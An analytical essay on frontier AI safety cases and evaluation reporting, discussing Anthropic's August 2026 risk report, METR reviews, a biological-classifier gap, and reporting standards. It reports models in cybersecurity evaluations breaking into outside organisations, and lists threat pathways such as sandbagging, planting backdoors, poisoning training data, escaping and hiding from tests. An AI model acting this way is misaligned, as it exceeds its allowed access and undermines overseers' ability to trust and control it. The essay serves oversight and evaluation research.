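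Defence in depth is harder to transfer to AI. Many different failures at a reactor can lead to the same outcome, core damage followed by a release of radioactive material, so one containment building protects against causes that nobody listed. The harms from an AI model don't converge like that. A filter for questions about weapons doesn't stop an agent from breaking into another company's systems. The closest equivalents are general measures: releasing a model in stages, limiting what agents can reach, monitoring use, and keeping the ability to withdraw the model. A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, which is why Goemans and colleagues say that a safety case for an open model needs more foresight.

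### Making the gaps visible to whoever decides

Supporters of safety cases can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that a written case is better than none. Goemans and colleagues say that listing defeaters shows how a case could fail and where it needs work. For example, their own template shows that two of its completeness claims are bare assumptions, whereas a system card can depend on the same assumptions without mentioning them. On this view, a case with many open defeaters may be more trustworthy than one with none.

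That benefit depends on the decision-maker understanding the defeaters. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that a good safety case is "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of such understanding, especially now that AI can produce documents that look coherent. They also warn of "pathological coherence", in which a case is coherent only because its writers left out awkward facts or narrowed the system's boundary.

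They propose that decision-makers write their own statement, including a register of what they don't understand. For each item, the decision-makers record how well they understand it and whether the decision depends on it. An executive may not need to know how a test works if only its result matters. But if the decision depends on an assumption that the executive can't explain, the executive has to resolve it, justify relying on somebody else's judgement or decline to decide. At the Nimrod sign-off, a register like this would at least have required somebody to say whether the open hazards mattered.

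A team of four tried the method for 12 weeks on an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. When they compared their safety case with official British guidance on insider threats, they found hazards it had missed, including an agent that influences employees or helps a malicious employee gain access to systems. The team also concluded that the safety case couldn't support the original decision to deploy the agent, and replaced that decision with the smaller one of whether to invest in further safeguards and evidence.

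The trial is weak evidence that the method would work in a real company, because the team used an invented company, played the decision-makers and never ran the tests of understanding it had designed. The team found the hazards by looking outside the safety case, at a field where people had already thought about trusted insiders. A register of what an executive doesn't understand could not have revealed these hazards, because an executive can only record a gap that somebody has noticed.

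## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report as an example

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report divides the expected harm from misaligned models into parts, one of which is harm through pathways missing from the report's list. Anthropic rates that part as low. Collman and colleagues found that none of the five older frameworks they examined provided for an estimate of total risk, so even a one-word rating is an advance. Anthropic also gives enough of its reasoning for outsiders to dispute it.

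### Three threats, as of 15 July

The report runs to 186 pages and covers three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development (R&D), and chemical and biological weapons. It omits cyberattack, nuclear weapons and manipulation, which are also missing from the company's capability thresholds, so it can't support a verdict on the overall danger from Anthropic's models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) finds it odd to leave out cyberattack. He accepts that a cyberattack might not be catastrophic enough on its own, but thinks a developer has to deal with the danger in practice.

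Anthropic published the report on 14 August, but its coverage date is 15 July. The misalignment section focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", which Anthropic uses only internally. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and had not been through the full set of pre-release tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Claude Opus 5 came out after the coverage date, so the report's ratings don't apply to it.

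Section 2.17 briefly lists what the misalignment analysis excludes. According to Mowshowitz, the analysis covers only risks from present models. That includes the risk that a misaligned present model makes a later one misaligned, but not the risk from a later model that is misaligned for another reason. This limit is reasonable for a report that Anthropic reissues every few months, but the rating can go out of date as soon as the company trains a stronger model.

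The threat model also covers only deliberate harm, so it excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, even if the damage is the same. Mowshowitz objects that most of what went wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach was incidental harm that agents caused while pursuing other goals. Readers may take "misalignment risk is low" to mean that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, but the analysis doesn't cover accidents.

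### Listed, unlisted and engineered harm

Anthropic starts with the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations in the covered models, after allowing for whatever its safeguards prevent. A computation counts as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's rules for the model, and if it could affect what the model does. The division has three parts, which can be written as

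$$R = R_{\text{listed}} + R_{\text{unlisted}} + R_{\text{engineered}}$$

The engineered term is for misalignment that a person or an AI causes on purpose, for example by poisoning training data. The other two terms are for misalignment that arises without anyone intending it. They differ only in whether the harm comes through one of these eight pathways:

1. holding back effort across safety research in general
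2. undermining particular pieces of safety research
3. planting backdoors in code to help later misaligned models
4. poisoning the training data of later models
5. escaping from the company and operating independently
6. running inside the company, persistently and without authorisation
7. undermining research at other large AI developers
8. undermining decisions in major governments

Anthropic breaks the listed term down further, into harm from known misalignment, from unknown misalignment that shows up across many situations, and from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. Each of these is a product of three factors:

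$$\text{expected harm} = \text{probability} \times \text{harm if it occurs} \times \text{fraction not prevented}$$

To use invented numbers, if an event has a 1% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm and safeguards would prevent 80% of that harm, the expected harm is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.2 = 2 units.

Mowshowitz calls these formulas accounting identities, since they are true by definition and don't reduce any risk. They still show which quantities have to be small. A small listed term doesn't imply that the unlisted term is small, and nobody can assign values to the three factors for an event that hasn't been described.

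Because the total is a sum, it also can't be lower than its largest part. Anthropic rates both the unlisted and the engineered terms as low, so the total should be at least low. The company did rate the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in February, but it added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Mowshowitz points out that the rating for engineered misalignment alone rules out a "very low" total. The words have no strict definitions, so Anthropic may have meant something looser, but then readers can't add the ratings up.

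### Claim 7

Anthropic's whole case for a low unlisted term is Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient," in section 2.13. In outline, Anthropic argues that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, that the eight pathways cover the possibilities it could think of, and that for each pathway it has a strong case that the harm is unlikely or that the company would stop it in time. The first two points amount to a report that Anthropic looked hard for other pathways and found none. The third concerns only the listed pathways, so it doesn't support a low unlisted term.

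Claims 1 to 6 take up about 36 pages and Claim 7 about two, according to the table of contents. Length is a poor measure of an argument, and there may not be much more to say about pathways nobody has thought of. More surprisingly, none of the four headings in the limitations section is about a missing pathway. They cover reasons why the analysis of the listed pathways might be wrong: hidden capabilities, sudden changes as models grow, models that recognise tests, and misalignment that appears only in unusual contexts.

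Mowshowitz thinks the list is useful and necessary but can't show what Claim 7 uses it to show. Anthropic wrote down eight dangers and then worked out an answer to each, so its success with those eight is weak evidence about dangers it didn't list. It would be good evidence only if the eight were like a "held out test set", meaning problems that the company had not prepared for.

Anthropic claimed less for earlier versions of the list. In 2025 it published a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, its first attempt at this kind of analysis. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people and identified nine "representative" pathways. Anthropic wrote at the time of analysing the "most salient pathways". A list of representative or salient pathways can leave some out and still be good, but Claim 7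 requires that any omitted pathways be unimportant. A year of revision probably improved the list, but a company revising its own list is a much weaker check than a separate team writing one from scratch.

### The better argument for a low value

Some of the report's other claims give better support than Claim 7 does for thinking that the risk from unlisted pathways is low. Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, by which Anthropic means the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. If true, this counts against every pathway that depends on long concealment, including those nobody has listed.

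However, this argument covers only harm that requires concealment. Outside reviewers found the same weakness in Google DeepMind's case about scheming. Anthropic also says that models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, and that many of its other claims fail if Claim 1 is false.

A less obvious problem is how the report defines "severe" misalignment. Claims 3 and 4 are that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely or would do little expected harm. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, misalignment is "severe" if it could contribute to one of the priority pathways. Claims 3 and 4 therefore don't cover misalignment that could cause a catastrophe only through an unlisted pathway. Mowshowitz worries that definitions like this turn a set of example threats into the only threats that matter.

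The incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating also fit the list badly. The company attributed the change to disclosures that some models in cybersecurity evaluations had broken into outside organisations while trying to finish an exercise. Escaping a test environment is a little like the fifth pathway, but an attack on an ordinary company isn't on the list. None of the incidents was catastrophic, so they don't refute Claim 7, but they show serious misbehaviour that the eight pathways would not have led anyone to expect.

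The evidence gives fair support to a low rating for unlisted pathways that need sustained concealment. For sudden or unconcealed harm, the rating depends mainly on Anthropic's judgement that it would have thought of anything important.

### The pathway that METR found

METR, an outside reviewer, had already found an omission in Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026. The automated R&D section of that report argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. In a review published in May, METR objected that the argument missed the possibility of AI research accelerating substantially before full automation.

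Simple arithmetic shows why partial automation matters. Suppose that models do half of the work in a research project almost instantly, and people do the other half at their usual speed. The project takes half as long, so research goes twice as fast, yet the models haven't fully replaced a single researcher. In general, if models take over a share $f$ of the work in this way, the speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

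At 80% the speed-up is fivefold. Evidence that a model can't replace researchers entirely shows only that $f$ is below 1.

METR also criticised the evidence for the pathway that Anthropic had considered. Anthropic had surveyed staff who used the model, and METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were not detailed enough. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. Other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field, led METR to agree that the risk was very low. Someone who compared only the two conclusions would miss that METR thought Anthropic's argument was inadequate.

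The August report does cover partial acceleration. Its threshold for AI research is now that automation doubles the pace of progress compared with the pace before AI helped. Anthropic treats this as a possible early warning of much faster progress, and said in the report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It also reported a test of whether models can find the root cause of problems from its own past research. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. That comparison is relevant to whether a model could replace the staff, but it doesn't show how much a model scoring 62.8% speeds up the people it works with.

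Anthropic acknowledged that this part of its evidence had weakened. In the report, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said it was less confident about Model 2 than about earlier models because the most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

### What reviewers could see

METR reviewed two sections of the August report, with very different access for each. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their October review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.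 *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's position as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

Reviewers who have only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from its evidence and suggest pathways its writers forgot. They are much less likely to discover that a safeguard wasn't running somewhere, or that staff had seen something the report doesn't mention. METR (2026) had somewhat more to work from in March, when it reviewed a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 using an unredacted version and other materials. Its main disagreement was about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, since the model might have recognised the tests.

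METR had access to a private version of the August report's automated R&D section and extensive other non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold by then. These conclusions are compatible because a warning is supposed to come before the danger. The low risk could reassure someone deciding whether the July models were safe to use, but someone deciding how quickly to prepare for the next models needed to know that the July models might already have crossed the threshold.

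The two sections deal with different questions, so the difference in access can't fully explain the difference in findings. Still, an outsider can hardly judge how much a company's research has sped up without the company's data. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, can request an external review of these reports, but it had not done so when the August report came out.

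### Eleven months without the biological classifiers

Anthropic itself discovered the most serious omission in the February report. The company runs classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons, and it first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. Until April 2026, the classifiers did not cover any traffic on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models' answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with a model.

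The February report appeared while the gap was still open. Anthropic now says it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Testing the classifiers more thoroughly would not have revealed the problem, because they may have worked properly wherever they ran. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier stops 99% of the dangerous requests that reach it, but 5% of all dangerous requests go through a channel where it is switched off. Then about 6% get through instead of 1%, and improving the classifier from 99% to 99.9% would only reduce the total to about 5.1%.

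To look for misuse, Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the exercise transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes.

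The clean result is fairly strong for the 62, since people read every one, but weaker for the exercises. If 34 of those 378 transcripts had contained real misuse, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about 5% of the time. The whole search also depends on how reliably Sonnet 5 flagged dangerous content. Anthropic judges it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

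Although its search for misuse turned up nothing alarming, Anthropic now rates the chemical and biological risk from its models in February as low, up from the "very low" it published at the time. The change reflects what the company had failed to consider more than any harm it found. Having found one gap of this kind, Anthropic also now thinks it more likely that there are others it doesn't know about, which is the correct way to handle completeness uncertainty.

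The same reasoning applies to Claim 7. The February report covered the same three threats, and important omissions have since emerged in two of them: partial acceleration in the research section and the contractor platforms in the weapons section. Someone who had given each section an independent 10% chance of such an omission would have expected two or more only about 3% of the time. That person should now think omissions are more common than 10%, including in the misalignment section. (The two omissions are not equally serious, and METR's did not change the final rating. But people discover an omission only if they look in the right place, so two is a minimum.)

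Anthropic also narrowed one of the hazards on its list. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the people who might make them. It now covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for human experts who are in short supply. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but fall short of the new threshold. Mowshowitz accepts that replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. Because of the change, a finding of "below the threshold" rules out less in the August report than in the February one.

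Readers can make most of these criticisms only because Anthropic published the material for them. It listed the changes to its thresholds, corrected its earlier rating and disclosed the classifier gap partly so that other developers would check for the same gap. It also published a review of the misalignment section by an instance of Mythos 5 that had access to internal documents. The review called the section largely faithful but said that part of it was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and that Anthropic had entirely redacted an incident it could have described in general terms. An Anthropic model is hardly an independent reviewer of Anthropic's models, as the review acknowledged, but the company called the criticisms fair.

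The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its safeguards. Other developers may have no such gaps, or they may not have looked for them. Ranking companies by the number of gaps they admit would put Anthropic below a company that had never checked.

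## How to report a narrow clean result to decision-makers

The executives, board members and regulators who decide on a release usually read a summary of the test results, so they may not learn of a gap even if the company has found and documented it. If the summary reads "no significant weapons risk found", they can't tell whether testers examined every kind of weapon or only one. The testers know which kinds they examined, so they could write a more accurate summary with little extra work.

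### What a decision-maker needs to know

Unless testers have found a danger, each hazard on the developer's list has one of four statuses:

- Tested and clean: the test had a good chance of detecting the danger and did not detect it.
- Tested but inconclusive: the test was too small, too weak or too unlike real use to support a conclusion.
- Listed but untested: somebody thought of the hazard, but nobody has run a test.
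- Not testable by this evaluator: the test needs classified knowledge, dangerous materials or access that the evaluator doesn't have.

Different reasons for lacking a clear result lead to different decisions. A company can deal with an untested hazard by spending money or delaying the release. Neither helps with nuclear weapon design, where the company needs a government laboratory to run the test and share enough of the result to act on. Inconclusive results are easy to misfile, because if a form offers only "danger found" and "no danger found", people will record them as "no danger found".

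A status means little unless testers also report the model version, the safeguards that were on, and the elicitation method. OpenAI points out that performance also depends on the "harness", the software through which a model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes, so testers should describe that too.

The decision-maker also needs to know the strongest claim the result supports and what would change that claim. Testers should write both, because they know where the test was weak. If they leave out the claim, readers have to supply their own, which may well be too broad. If they leave out what would change it, people may keep quoting the claim after the developer has retrained the model or given it new tools.

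### Rewriting "no significant weapons risk found"

Consider again the hypothetical developer that tested its model only on virology and then announced that the model was safe with respect to weapons. Suppose the system card reads "no significant weapons risk found", based on the following invented results. The model correctly answered 31% of 120 questions about laboratory work on viruses, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The testers had decided in advance that a score below 40% would rule out expert-level help. The model also attempted 10 longer tasks about obtaining a dangerous virus, once each and without a search tool, and completed none.

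Most of the original sentence doesn't fit this evidence. "Weapons" should be "laboratory work on viruses". "Risk" depends on who uses the model and what other obstacles they face, but the questions measured only what the model can do. "Significant" means a score of 40% here, and the reader should see that number. "Found" is accurate but leaves out what the testers examined.

A better summary would read:

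> Testers asked Model M about laboratory work on viruses, using a version with no refusal training or outside tools. It scored 31%. They had decided beforehand that a score below 40% would rule out expert-level help, so they conclude that Model M, without outside tools, is unlikely to give a beginner such help. Their tests on obtaining a virus were inconclusive. Nobody has tested the model on bacteria, toxins, chemical weapons or radiological weapons, and the company cannot test nuclear weapon design. These results support no conclusion about weapons risk as a whole. A score of 40% or more with better tools or extra training would overturn the virology conclusion.

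An executive can read this in about half a minute. The coverage table gives the same information by hazard:

| Hazard subdomain | Status | Evidence | Strongest supported claim | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work on viruses | Tested and clean | 31% on 120 questions; rule-out score 40% | Unlikely to give a beginner expert-level help without outside tools | A score of 40% or more with better tools or extra training |
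| Obtaining a virus | Tested but inconclusive | 0 of 10 tasks, one attempt each, no search tool | None | More tasks, repeated attempts and a search tool |
| Bacteria and toxins | Listed but untested | None | None | A first test |
| Chemical weapons | Listed but untested | None | None | A first test |
| Radiological weapons | Listed but untested | None | None | A first test |
| Nuclear weapon design | Not testable by this evaluator | None | None | A test by a government laboratory |

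The list will leave out any hazard that nobody thought of, so the developer should add a line on how the list was compiled, such as "Two staff biologists drew up this list in March, and nobody outside the company has reviewed it."

The developer could truthfully claim that the model passed 100% of the tests that gave a conclusive result. One of the table's six rows is clean, although that fraction depends on how the developer divides up the hazards.

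Real results also differ from row to row. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes tests of how much one model added to what people could do in several weapons domains. Radiological weapons were the most concerning. In chemistry, the testers detected no scientific benefit, but the model's help improving the practical side of an existing plan came close to the level they considered material. Even a table with its own row for chemical weapons would have hidden that difference.

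### Existing standards for test reports

Developers can use *STREAM (ChemBio)* as a template for reporting chemical and biological tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote its 28 reporting criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under STREAM, a developer describes the threat model behind each test, the exact model version, the active safeguards and how it elicited the model's capabilities. The developer also states what score would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether it chose that score before running the test.

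A report should say how strongly a low score counts against an ability and how strongly a high score counts for it, because readers given only the score would have to guess. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a score below 60% on multiple-choice laboratory questions is strong evidence against expert-level ability, because the questions are much easier than real laboratory work. A score above 60% is only minor evidence for that ability, and a reason to test further.

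STREAM also covers what would change the conclusion. In another invented example, a developer tells the British and American government institutes before testing that any three of five listed results would raise the model's risk rating. This makes it harder to move the threshold after seeing the scores. A report that follows STREAM includes how long staff had to consider the results before release and any notable disagreement about them. Both would help a board decide how much weight to give the conclusion.

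STREAM has no criterion for listing hazards that nobody tested. It applies mainly to one test at a time, so a developer could get full marks for its report on a virology test without mentioning nerve agents. It does require the developer to connect its overall conclusion to the evidence, which makes it easier to notice when a developer uses a virology result to support a claim about weapons in general. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM measures the quality of reporting and that nobody should use it directly to judge whether a model is safe.

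Yu and colleagues recommend that every safety benchmark include a section stating which kinds of risk it covers and excludes, and what it assumes about how people will use the model. About a third of the benchmarks they reviewed do something like this. They also recommend calling a test result an "observed frequency" instead of a "probability", because "a 0.1% probability of harm" sounds like a forecast about real use, when the testers only observed one bad answer in 1,000 prompts.

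*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) warns that the benchmark "only has negative predictive power". A bad score shows a weakness, but a good score means only that the testers haven't identified one. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, expected people to misread good scores and promised clear guidance on interpreting them.

The MLCommons grading system shows how hard it is to report a narrow result without misleading readers. MLCommons considered using stars, letters or medals, but decided against them because people seemed more likely to misinterpret them. Its best grade is instead "Low risk", for a model that gives unsafe answers to at most 0.1% of the test prompts. Those prompts were short, simple and in English, and didn't include the tricks a skilled attacker would use. A reader who sees "Low risk" could easily think it describes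 the model in general.

MLCommons made each model's overall grade the lowest of its grades across the hazard categories, so that a good average couldn't hide one bad result. This rule is sensible, but it covers only the categories that were tested. MLCommons identified 13 categories and tested 7, because testing the other 6 wasn't feasible. A model graded "Low risk" in all 7 would be "Low risk" overall, even with 6 categories untested. Developers who use a lowest-grade rule should list the untested categories next to the overall grade.

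*AILuminate* (2025) describes the next major version, which sets rules for how companies advertise their results. If a company changes a tested system, for example by adding standing instructions, it must present the changed system as untested. Results from retired versions of the benchmark must carry a warning that they are obsolete. MLCommons also asks whether a reasonable person would believe that the benchmark covers something it doesn't, which is a good test for any safety report. However, MLCommons recorded that it had not adopted one of the remedies on its own checklist, a prominent statement that the benchmark covers little of the possible input.

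### What the law requires developers to report

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments done under the developer's own safety framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Because this duty is tied to assessments done under the framework, it doesn't clearly require the report to mention a hazard that the framework omits.

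SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. For partial coverage, this rule could matter more than the duty to publish. A developer that tested only virology and announced "no significant weapons risk found" would have to explain why it thought that statement was reasonable.

A developer that follows the EU's Code of Practice sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model, justifying its view that the systemic risks are acceptable. The report also describes the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. The public may get only a summary, so a regulator could see a full account of the gaps while customers see almost none of it.

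According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. Such an audit should catch a developer that didn't run a test it promised, but it is less likely to catch one that never promised the test.

### How published reports measure up

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are now old, and their reports predate STREAM. Of the 23 criteria the paper counted, 16 were each fully or partly met by at least one report. None of the three reports met the other seven, which included stating concretely what would overturn the conclusion.

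A missing detail can make a test result misleading. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier version, in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio later ran the version it recommends, in which the model has to pick out all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it had reached expert level. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other sources, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The human scores for one of the six tests came from a harder version.

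The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, examined coverage in a comparison of eight developers' reports from November 2025. Google's tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro covered biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on biology in some detail but ran no chemical tests. Meta wrote that it had assessed whether Llama 4 could help with attacks using such weapons, but gave no scope or method. Five of the eight developers didn't mention tests of autonomous AI research.

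"Not mentioned" describes only the published report, and a company may have run tests that it didn't publish. The comparison is also a year old, and Anthropic has since closed one of the gaps by having chemists probe Mythos 5. But it shows that, at the time, a clean result for "chemical and biological risk" could rest on tests of both risks or of only one, and someone had to compare eight documents to find out which.

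Benchmarks have similar problems even before developers quote them. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scored 26 popular benchmarks on how well they guard against misleading the people who rely on them. All 26 carried a significant risk in at least one of five areas, including coverage and how easily people can understand the benchmark. The scores rest on expert judgement and start from the worst case, with each benchmark earning points for the precautions it takes. They identify ways a benchmark could mislead readers but don't measure how often this happens.

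A good report can also fail because nobody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 outside evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a model change or a new safeguard. It traced some effect on policy for 40 of 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

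The 86% somewhat overstates inaction, because a fix counted only if the company documented it publicly and attributed it to the finding. But those findings identified actual flaws. A row marked "listed but untested" is less likely to prompt action than a demonstrated danger, so developers can't expect disclosure alone to get the gaps filled.

Somebody also needs the authority to act on a coverage table. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the large developers had published fuller safety frameworks, but some still lacked clear decision authority, numerical thresholds or independent audits.

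### Whether auditors would check coverage

An auditor could question the coverage table as well as the test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which express how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly comment on a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the full range of the company's systems, procedures and risks. At the highest level, they can rule out serious deception by the company.

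Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They want the leading developers to reach the next level soon. The top two aren't yet feasible.

The levels partly reflect coverage, because a higher level involves a wider examination. But a reader can't tell from the number alone which hazards the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues want auditing to cover four broad kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They allow individual audits to concentrate on particular areas and leave it to auditors collectively to cover the rest. A thorough audit of a company's virology safeguards could therefore justify great confidence in those safeguards without covering radiological weapons.

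The proposed audit report would help because it states the audit's scope next to its level and conclusions. It also lists the conditions under which the findings remain valid, and a finding lapses when an important condition no longer holds. Auditors could choose their own criteria instead of only checking against the company's, which matters because a company's policies, the law and common practice can all omit the same hazard.

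The largest American developers have promised audits that are much less defined. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee everything. The controls should cover risks including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and companies should keep their models from hacking into systems unintentionally.

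An auditor can check whether a company's controls work without checking whether it has controls for every serious hazard. The word "including" allows for other risks, so a determined auditor could ask about radiological weapons or manipulation, but Mascellino's account describes no requirement to do so.

According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The minimum internal standards for the controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so companies may agree on an auditor's task a month before they have settled the standards to audit against.

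*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes how developers, who hold the data and control access to the models, largely determine what gets assessed, who assesses it, who pays and what the public learns. A company that writes its auditor's instructions can omit the same hazard from the audit that it omitted from its tests. A simple remedy would be to have the auditor list hazards before seeing the company's list, and to publish how many entries didn't match.

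### Whether anyone reads the caveats

One objection is that busy people skip the caveats, and there is good experimental evidence that people fail to notice what a list leaves out. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start, some with several of the main branches removed. People who saw the incomplete diagrams should have moved the missing probability to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics did much the same.

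A general warning that "other hazards may exist" is unlikely to achieve much. A developer should list each untested hazard in the results table, in a row the same size as the others, and put the limit into the claim itself so that it remains when somebody copies the claim into a slide. An example is "Unlikely to give a beginner expert-level help with laboratory work on viruses". If the developer instead writes "No significant weapons risk found" and follows it with a paragraph of limitations, anyone who drops that paragraph turns the result into a broad claim.

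Developers may also worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments on how people react to figures presented with their uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust in the figure only slightly, and verbal statements of uncertainty accounted for most of the loss. The experiments used figures such as unemployment, so they are only indirect evidence about untested hazards, but they give developers a reason to write "31%, with a margin of 8 points" instead of "results may vary".

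A release form can also make decision-makers engage with the gaps by requiring a signature against every hazard without a clean result. An executive could still sign carelessly, but couldn't later claim not to have been told about a gap, such as chemical weapons.

### What attackers could learn from the gaps

A published list of untested hazards might show attackers what to try, and the danger depends on how specific each entry is. "We have not tested radiological weapons" gives an attacker little, since anyone with access to the model can test it themselves. "Our biological classifiers do not run on this platform" is much more useful to an attacker because it identifies where a safeguard is missing. Anthropic was right to close a gap of this kind in its contractor platforms before disclosing it.

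Developers can handle sensitive details as McCaslin and colleagues propose, by leaving them out of the public report and giving them to an independent party, such as a government institute, which confirms in the report that it has seen them. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose full audit reports for boards and executives, and in some cases regulators, with redacted versions for the public. SB 53 also allows redactions for reasons such as public safety, but the developer must justify them as far as it safely can and keep the original for five years.

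Sensitive details of a row should go in a private annex, but the row itself should stay in the public table. In the example, the table would still list chemical weapons as untested, while the annex might name the agents of most concern and the safeguards that nobody has tried to break. If the developer removed the whole row, the public would again read a virology result as a weapons result. The people deciding on the release need both documents, since the reasons for secrecy don't apply to them.

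### Acting when a hazard cannot be ruled out

The most serious objection is that honestly listing untested hazards could paralyse decisions. Every model has some, so a rule against releasing models with untested hazards would prevent all releases. Even discussing 24 of them for an hour each would take a board three working days.

A developer that hasn't ruled out a hazard can add safeguards instead of ignoring the hazard or stopping the release. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against biological and chemical weapons because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI took a similar precaution when it released GPT-5, treating the model as having High capability in biology and chemistry although it had no definite proof that the model could help a beginner cause severe harm.

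Some arithmetic shows when this makes sense. Suppose an untested hazard would cause 5,000 units of harm, and a safeguard would prevent 80% of that harm at a cost of 10 units in staff time and lost usefulness (invented numbers). The safeguard is worth adding if the probability $p$ that the model poses the hazard is above

$$p^{*} = \frac{\text{cost}}{\text{harm} \times \text{share prevented}} = \frac{10}{5{,}000 \times 0.8} = 0.25\%$$

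The decision-maker only needs to judge whether $p$ is above 1 in 400. A best guess of 2% could be seven times too high and the safeguard would still be worth having.

The same calculation shows which clean results should change the decision. A clean result from a test with a sensitivity of 0.1 lowers a probability of 2% only to 1.8%, so the developer should keep the safeguard. A clean result from a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 lowers the same 2% to about 0.2%, and the safeguard is no longer quite worth its cost. "Cannot rule out" then means that the evidence hasn't brought the probability below the level at which the safeguard is worth its cost.

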